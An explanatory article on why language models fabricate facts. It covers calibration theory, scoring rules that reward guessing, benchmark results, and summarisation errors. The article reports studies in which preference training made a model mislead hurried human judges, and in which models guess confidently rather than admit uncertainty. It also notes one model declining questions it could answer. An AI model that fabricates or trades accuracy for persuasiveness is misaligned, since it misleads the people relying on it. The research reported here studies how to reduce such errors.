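A model may be too limited for the task even when the text contains the information it needs. Models that predicted each word from the previous two were common in the 1980s and 1990s. Such a model uses only the words "out of" to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It therefore makes the same prediction for both, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

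Some modern models have a similar problem counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. These models process tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably.

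False statements in the training text also cause errors. The theorem assumes error-free text to show that models make errors even then, and the false statements in real text should raise the error rate. Unfamiliar prompts are another cause. Few people ask whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, and a model may respond as if the question were a more common one.

The last cause is computational hardness. If someone securely encrypts a random message and asks a model to decrypt it without the key, the model can't tell the right message from a wrong one. It therefore fails the Is-It-Valid test, and a calibrated model will write wrong decryptions even after training on many correct ones.

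### A test with films and invented biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between singletons and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training text. They based the work on Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem, which covered arbitrary facts but not prompts or "I don't know" responses.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. It then generated 10,000 new records, and any that weren't true counted as hallucinations. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

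That is only half as steep as the rule of thumb from the birthday example. The result is still consistent with the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, and the models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose.

In their second experiment, Miao and Kearns further trained four small pretrained models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. They wrote 10,000 biographies with seven details each, including a birth date, a college and an employer, and repeated some more than others to produce singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, lower singleton rates went with fewer hallucinations, and also with faster learning of the facts.

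The theorem suggests that making a model less calibrated could reduce its errors, and Miao and Kearns also tested this. At a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. This made the smaller T5 model overconfident about the repeated facts, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it.

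The benefit depended on timing. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Repetition at both stages made little or no difference in any of the four models. Most chat assistants have the same general design as GPT-2, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to what developers could gain. Repetition could also make a model bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

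These experiments are good evidence that rare facts lead to fabrication, because only the frequency of the facts changed. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because Miao and Kearns studied small models that learned simple facts in a late stage of training, and found that the numerical relationship varied too much between models to treat the bound as an equation. The test was also not fully independent, since the paper lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala.

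### The assumptions that matter

The bound guarantees errors only if the model is well calibrated. Its other terms depend on the facts and the amount of text, but $\delta$, which measures miscalibration, depends on how developers train the model, and a developer willing to make it large can avoid the errors.

The bound is also useful only when wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the first correction is at least 100% and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with one right option and no "I don't know". With two options, the error rate is at least as high as the lowest misclassification rate that the model's design allows.

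The singleton theorem also assumes that facts follow no pattern. This holds well for birthdays, but the length of a drug trial is partly predictable, because 8 and 12 weeks are more common than 9 or 11. A model can therefore guess a trial's length more accurately than a birthday. The singleton rate would overstate the model's errors on trial lengths, though its guesses would still often be wrong.

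Another assumption is that users ask about the topics in the training text, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic but expect error rates to be even higher when it doesn't hold. That seems right for questions about obscure people, but if users mostly asked about capital cities, a model with a 20% error rate on its training distribution could do much better. Documents the user supplies are a separate case, because the missing fact may be in the prompt.

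The theorem counts a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, so for long texts the bound applies to the share of responses with a mistake, not the number of mistakes.

The result does not depend on next-token prediction or on any particular neural network design. Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one word at a time matters no more here than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Any method that fits a model to the distribution of text has the same problem if the resulting model is calibrated.

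### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues limit their claim to base models, which have had only pretraining. They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the work for general readers, they call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

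A finished assistant can therefore avoid these errors if post-training teaches it when to abstain, though the usual way of scoring tests discourages abstaining. But the assistant would then no longer write as people do, since people state many facts that it would have to leave out.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and count any other output as a hallucination. They then use diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

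If we list all models and all questions in order, we can define a set of right answers in which the answer to the first question differs from the first model's, the answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the right answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training doesn't prevent these errors, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training.

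The argument is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues constructed the truth in their proof to contradict the models. The proof doesn't show that the real world contradicts them in this way, or that the models would be wrong about anything people ask.

The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a question has a correct answer, because the output differs from that answer. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Both theorems can therefore be true, and much of the dispute is about whether an honest refusal is an error. For someone relying on a summary, it plainly isn't, because "the document doesn't give the trial's length" misleads nobody, while an invented "eight weeks" does.

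Researchers still disagree about how much the diagonal argument matters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates it and concludes that every model, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some queries. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that infinitely many mathematical functions can't be calculated by any computer, yet computers are very useful for the functions people need. This is a good reply, because infinitely many questions can still make up a tiny share of those that people ask. A proof that the error rate isn't exactly zero doesn't establish whether it is 20% or one in a billion.

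### Avoiding errors by saying less

A model can also avoid errors by making only safe statements. A summariser that always wrote "This document discusses several topics" would seldom be wrong, but nobody would want to use it. In a separate line of theory, researchers study this trade-off between validity (producing only correct output) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of correct output).

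Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began this work in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). In their model, a "language" is a set of valid strings, which can stand for the true statements about the world. An algorithm has a list of candidate languages and sees strings from one of them, without knowing which. It must produce new strings from that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can eventually do this without error for any list of candidates, even an infinite one, as long as the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

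The algorithm succeeds by narrowing its output. Suppose the strings so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the language could be the multiples of 4 or all even numbers. 16 is correct in both cases, but 6 is correct only in the second. An algorithm that keeps to multiples of 4 will never make an error, but it will miss half of the language if the language is all even numbers. Researchers call an extreme loss of variety "mode collapse".

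In this small example, more data would settle the matter, because a 6 would eventually appear if the rule were "even numbers". *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that for most collections of candidate languages, no amount of correct examples is enough. The result covers a large class of models that includes next-token predictors. If such a model has full breadth, meaning it can produce every unseen valid string, it must also hallucinate by producing invalid ones. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), found the same conflict under every formal definition of breadth in the earlier work.

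This result doesn't depend on calibration, so it gives separate support to Kalai and colleagues. But it is more abstract, because it concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. Its standard of full breadth is also very demanding, since a useful assistant doesn't have to be able to produce every true sentence.

More recent papers therefore examine how much breadth a model has to give up. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) follows other recent work in measuring breadth by density, roughly the proportion of valid strings that the algorithm covers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the algorithm to make some errors. It proves that for every combination of density and hallucination rate, there is a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. It is still an open question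 when allowing more errors would increase breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that their impossibility result no longer holds if the algorithm sees examples of invalid strings, labelled as invalid. It can then achieve both validity and full breadth for any list of candidate languages that can be numbered. Pretraining provides no such labels, but post-training can when a person or a program marks an answer as wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that this feedback could be crucial for reducing hallucinations without making a model's output too narrow.

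## What later training and test scoring change

Whether post-training makes a model more accurate depends on what the training rewards. Developers usually combine training the model to imitate chosen answers, rewarding answers that people prefer, and rewarding answers that pass a program's check.

### Imitating chosen answers

Imitation training uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but on different text. People write or select good answers to sample requests, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. If the examples include sentences such as "The note doesn't give the trial's length", the model learns to write sentences like that.

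But the loss doesn't measure whether the model had any basis for the answer it imitates. Suppose someone who worked on the drug trial writes an example summary and adds from memory that the trial ran for twelve weeks. The duration is correct, but the note in the prompt doesn't give it, so the example teaches the model to add details that aren't in the note.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a similar problem in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using questions and answers. Their model was slow to learn answers that contained facts it didn't already have. As it learned them, it became more likely to get other facts wrong, including ones it had previously gotten right.

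### Rewards from human preference

Comparing answers is quicker than writing them. In preference training, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score $r$, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.1 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities.

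The reward is therefore a prediction of what people will like. Accurate summaries tend to score higher when the judges can spot errors. A judge with the trial note open may notice that "eight weeks" isn't in it, but one in a hurry may prefer the summary with a duration because it seems more complete.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, compared GPT-3 with versions that had further training. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time. The rate fell to 8% after imitation training, then rose to 17% when preference training was added. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, the score was 21% after imitation training and 41% after preference training. So compared with imitation training alone, adding preference training made the model more truthful about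 the world but less faithful to the documents it was given. These models are long out of date, and the balance may be different now.

Preference training can also make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer, including answers to questions about long passages. Training made the model more convincing but no more accurate, and on the passage questions the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24%. Someone with little time to check a summary of a long report is in much the same position as those judges.

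### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can replace the human judge. It compares the answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its reasoning this way. A confident tone doesn't raise the reward, so this method favours accuracy more directly than human preference does.

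However, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Summaries also have no answer key. A program can check that "212" appears in both the note and the summary, but deciding whether the summary still conveys that a result was "not statistically significant" again requires a judge, either a person or another model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that pass-or-fail rewards often weaken calibration and increase wrong answers in other subjects, because they don't penalise guessing. In their alternative, the model also states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

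$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 if the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.04 if it states 20%. When the real chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer that is likeliest to be right and reporting its chances honestly. In their tests, this reward substantially improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

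### Why rewards weaken calibration

In the earlier example, "March", "April" and "May" followed "funding was deferred to" in 60%, 32% and 8% of documents, and pretraining favoured a model that matched those shares. Now suppose the model scores 1 for the right month and 0 for any other, and has no other information about which month is right. It scores highest on average by always writing "March", which is right in 60% of cases, compared with 47% if it samples from the matching probabilities. But it now gives "March" a probability of 100%, so its probabilities no longer indicate how often it is right.

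The GPT-4 measurements that Kalai and colleagues reprinted show a loss of this kind. The average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after post-training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

The damage that preference training does to calibration may be partly superficial. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a preference-trained model looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. This suggests that training had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it.

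Some loss of calibration to the training text is desirable, because the theorem of Kalai and colleagues implies that an assistant that never fabricates must be poorly calibrated to that text. Readers instead need the assistant's expressed confidence to roughly match how often it is right.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing optimal

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat assistants what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and the other two invented different phrases. None mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain or said it didn't know. All three had been through post-training, but it hadn't stopped them from guessing.

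"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers choose training data, model designs and methods largely by test scores, and that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer highest, then no answer, then a wrong answer, but these tests give a wrong answer the same score as no answer.

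Two OpenAI models are an example of how misleading the result can be. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table is correct answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

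On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

They also examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. In WildBench, another language model gives each reply to a real user request a score out of 10. The scoring instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help solve the problem. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a helpful-looking reply that contains an invented fact.

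### The abstention threshold

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to earn

$$p-L(1-p)$$

by answering. This is more than zero when $p(1+L)>L$, so the model should answer only if

$$p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L=3$, the threshold $t$ is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At 80%, answering earns 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 points on average. At 70%, answering loses 0.20 points on average, so abstaining is better. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so ordinary accuracy scoring always favours a guess.

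A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. They therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In the usual "closed rubric", the question doesn't mention the scoring.

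### Answering twice on SimpleQA

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues gave four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared the models' ordinary answers with those produced by a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, each model answered each question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. The software returned the first answer if they agreed and "I don't know" if they didn't.

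The results below are for prompts that included no scoring rule. Each share of wrong answers is the accuracy score minus the published score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Correct, ordinary | Correct, answering twice | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, answering twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
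| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Having the models answer twice removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of them and one-third of those in Claude Opus 4.5. It also discarded some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

They then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of one point per error, answering twice raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. It also raised the scores of the other two models, and of all four at penalties of three and nine points.

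With no penalty, answering twice raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.73. The prompt in this case told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gain therefore shows that a second attempt can help a model guess, not that abstaining raises scores. With a one-point penalty, answering twice improved the scores even when the prompt didn't mention the scoring rule, so the penalty alone was enough to reward caution. Stating the rule made it possible to test the same model fairly with and without a penalty.

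Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also changed the ordinary answers. With a one-point penalty for errors, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the rule and 0.22 when it did. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, abstained less when the prompt told it that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 because it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly.

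Telling a model that errors lose points evidently makes it more cautious, but these models were still overconfident. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero on their ordinary answers, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

### Limits and criticism of the proposal

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people rarely tell an assistant how sure it needs to be. Hiding the scoring rule could also test whether a model can work out for itself how serious an error would be. Their three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which are common in conversation. They also didn't design the experiment to compare the four models fairly, since they used default settings and didn't adjust for cost.

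Another objection is that the idea is old, as The Algorithmic Bridge says directly in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a newsletter article about the 2025 preprint. The 2026 version largely concedes this, since it traces error penalties to work from 1970 and presents the stated rule as its own addition.

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), Wei Xing argues that people used to confident answers would abandon an assistant that often said it didn't know, and that estimating uncertainty for every question would cost too much. The experiment gives the cost objection some support, because answering twice and comparing the answers takes about three runs of the model instead of one. Neither objection contradicts the claim that accuracy scoring rewards guessing. But if customers reward guessing too, as Xing suggests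 they might, better tests would solve only part of the problem.

### A default "I don't know" that a familiar name can suppress

Abstaining at the right time requires some internal signal of whether the model has an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding part of such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for "features", patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

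In this model, features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features suppress them if the question names someone familiar. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. Nothing suppresses the default for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, so the model replies that it doesn't know.

The researchers then artificially turned on the features for a known answer, and the model claimed that Batkin played chess. This is good evidence that those features affect whether the model answers, and aren't just active when it does.

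The mechanism can also fail without any intervention, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't supply a correct title.

Post-training can therefore produce something like a habit of abstaining, but the habit depends partly on how familiar the model is with the subject. The study examined one small model that is now old, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model also answered the study's questions from memory. A document about a famous company might cause the same failure when the user asks for a detail that it doesn't contain, but the study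 didn't test that.

### How much current models differ

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that scores both a model's factual knowledge and its recognition of gaps in that knowledge. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

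Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Models answer without tools such as web search, and another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. Another model answers 80 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, so its rate is 10/20, or 50%. Both gave ten wrong answers, but the model that answered more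 questions correctly has the higher rate.

A low rate can also mean that a model knows little and rarely tries to answer. A model that refused every question would score 0%. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The net score avoids this problem by subtracting the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones, which amounts to a penalty of $L=1$. In Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose question set dates from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score was 46.

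By these rounded figures, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Fable 5.1 answered about 22% incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fable 5.1 would score higher if errors carried no penalty. With a penalty of three points per error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. So the better model depends heavily on how much an error harms the user.

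Developers have also moved in different directions between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 in July, Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on 1 September, and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 September. All three comparisons used questions from before version 1.1, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones above.

| New model | Change in accuracy | Hallucination rate, old model | Hallucination rate, new model |
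|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | up 7 points | 36% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | up 1.8 points | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | up 4 points | 92% | 51% |

All three new models gave more correct answers, but only GPT-6 Astra became less likely to answer wrongly when it didn't have the right answer. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its extra errors cancelled out its extra correct answers, so its overall score was level with Fable 5's. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training, since the models may differ in other ways, but they show that greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a model more likely to abstain.

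Test scoring has also begun to change. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, so a model can gain some credit by declining to answer.

AA-Omniscience gives models no document, so it tests recall rather than summarising. Fable 5.1's 69% therefore doesn't estimate how often it would add "eight weeks" to a summary of the trial note. A model that readily guesses about obscure points of law may still copy dates accurately from a page in its prompt.

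Document tasks need their own scoring rules, and some are strict. In its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. Work with a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement, so a model can score zero on a task by inventing a detail to fill a gap.

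## How a summary departs from a document the model was given

A model can still fabricate details when someone uploads the trial note and asks for a summary, even though the facts are in the prompt and the model only has to restate them.

This objection is right about the singleton result, which concerns facts a model has to recall from training. If the prompt contains a date, the model can copy it, however rarely that date appeared in the training text. But the note doesn't give the length of the trial, so a model that writes one anyway is guessing, just as it would guess a stranger's birthday.

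The main bound of Kalai and colleagues still applies to calibrated models, because it covers any kind of prompt. The Is-It-Valid problem is now to tell faithful summaries of the note from unfaithful ones. A model that mislabelled 2% of them would get at least about 4% of its summaries wrong, minus the two corrections. But with the note in the prompt, most mistakes are far easier to recognise than a stranger's wrong birthday, so this minimum error rate should be much lower.

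What the model learned in training still affects the probability of every token. A clear document moves most of the probability to faithful wording, but several things can weaken that effect, and sometimes the document never reaches the model.

### Learned associations compete with the document

Researchers publish successful trials more readily than unsuccessful ones, so a model's training text probably contains more reports of significant differences than of insignificant ones. Imagine that the ratio is nine to one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the wrong wording, given the document, are

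$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{document})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{document})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{document}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{document}\mid\text{right})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the ratio in the training text, which is 9 here. The second is small when the document fits the right wording much better than the wrong one. If the note plainly reports that the difference was not significant, this fraction might be 1/500. The odds of the wrong wording are then 0.018, a probability of about 2%. If the result is only implied in the note, the fraction might be 1/50, which raises the probability to about 15%.

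A language model doesn't literally do this calculation, but Hu, Tong and colleagues describe its answers in similar terms in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Their theorem covers an extreme case where the prompt doesn't favour either answer, so the association that was more frequent in training determines the answer. They accept that this can fail when a model has often seen the two possibilities together and has learned which details decide between them. This exception probably applies to trial results, because many papers report both significant and insignificant differences.

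Hu and colleagues tested four models on 500 everyday choices, each with a tempting answer that the prompt ruled out. Their leading example is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be there. Every prompt in the test contained the information the model needed, but Gemini got 18 wrong, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

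Documents can also contradict a specific fact that the model has learned. To study this, Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) asked each model every question in several wordings and kept those it answered consistently. They then gave the model a passage that either agreed with its answer or contradicted it, and told it to rely only on the passage. Some of the contradictions were absurd, such as a passage that attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

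GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its prior knowledge. But when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions made almost no difference to any of the six models. The 31-point gap probably overstates the risk for ordinary documents, since few of them are absurd.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that models followed the text they were given much more often. Each of 450 questions was preceded by a single sentence that answered it falsely, for example by naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence presented as a new source, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. After first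 answering from memory, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 85% of the most obscure subjects but only 54% of the best-known ones.

The two studies probably differ so much because Jeripity Venkata's questions closely matched the wording of the false sentence, so a model could answer by copying a name. Sun and colleagues' questions required it to rephrase the passage or draw a conclusion from it. Writing a summary involves both copying details and restating or interpreting the text. By this reasoning, the model should copy "212" and "March" from the trial note reliably, but is more likely to make mistakes when it restates what the trial found.

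The drug in the note is new, so the model has not learned another result that could replace the note's result in the summary. A summary would be more likely to misstate a note reporting that ibuprofen worked no better than placebo. The risk might also be greater if someone uploads a note after asking the assistant what it already knows about the drug, because the model's earlier answer is then part of the prompt.

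### Position and length

A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so a relevant token has more competition in a longer text. In a simplified case, one token out of $n$ is relevant and its raw score is higher than every other token's by a margin $m$. Its weight is then

$$w=\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+n-1}$$

If the relevant token's attention score is 8 higher than that of every other token, it gets 75% of the attention weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in a text of 100,000. Real models do many attention calculations in parallel and can learn larger score differences, so they don't have to get worse this quickly as texts get longer.

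The position of a passage in the prompt can matter as well as the prompt's length. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle. Not every newer model has this "lost in the middle" pattern. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly from any position. Claude 4.5 Haiku still had the pattern, and its accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. When instructed not to make things up, ChatGPT-5-mini began to fail in the middle and later parts of prompts that filled more than 60% of its capacity.

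Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, compared older and newer models from the same four developers. They put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filled the rest with other problems and their worked solutions. The table gives the share of 50 problems each model solved in prompts of about 64,000 tokens.

| Developer | Older model | At end | In middle | Newer model | At end | In middle |
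|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |
| Moonshot | Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |

Three of the four newer models had almost no difficulty with the middle of the prompt. But when Zhang and colleagues filled the prompt with unanswered problems instead, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt's length. Some of this drop may come from confusion about which problem to answer, which wouldn't arise with a summary.

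The mistakes are more relevant to summaries. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the problem was in the middle of the prompt, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models were able to solve the problems, since repeating the problem at the end of prompts of about 8,000 tokens brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points of their usual accuracy.

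The trial note is only four sentences long, so none of this should affect its summary. But if the same four sentences were on page 60 of a report about thirty trials, the summary might give this trial the sample size or result of one of the others. A reader who searched the report for the wrong number would find it.

The length of a document also directly affects its summary. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 court cases, mostly from 2025, and compared the results with summaries by legal experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, and its score on a checklist of key facts was only about 10% lower for cases of 512,000 tokens than for cases of 32,000. All 12 models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

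### What shortening leaves out

A summariser has to select some facts, merge others and infer how they fit together, and each of these steps can change the meaning. The model may leave the trial note's funding delay out of the summary. Merging "pain fell 12%" with "those who took the drug" can produce "the drug reduced pain by 12%", which turns a sequence of events into cause and effect. The model might also infer that the second phase will start in March, although in the note the sponsor has only postponed funding until then.

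Qualifications are easy to lose because a sentence still reads well without them. The faithful sentence about the trial has 24 words, twice as many as the one that credits the drug with the whole 12%, so a tight word limit favours the misleading version. Researchers have measured the same tendency in summaries of scientific papers.

In the legal study, omissions were more common than inventions. Dou and colleagues used a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. Of the checklist details in Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, 66.6% matched the experts' summaries, but the model included only 55.3% of the experts' details. For ten of the twelve models, the first percentage was at least 10 points higher than the second. The unmatched third of Gemini's details weren't necessarily false, because accurate details that the experts left out also counted as unmatched.

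The models' instructions included the checklist definitions, but their summaries still often left out rare items such as settlements and related cases. When models instead went through the documents piece by piece and listed the checklist items as they found them, they recovered on average 28 points more of the experts' details than the best models' summaries did. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a list doesn't need to be brief or read smoothly, but models could clearly find many of the details missing from the summaries.

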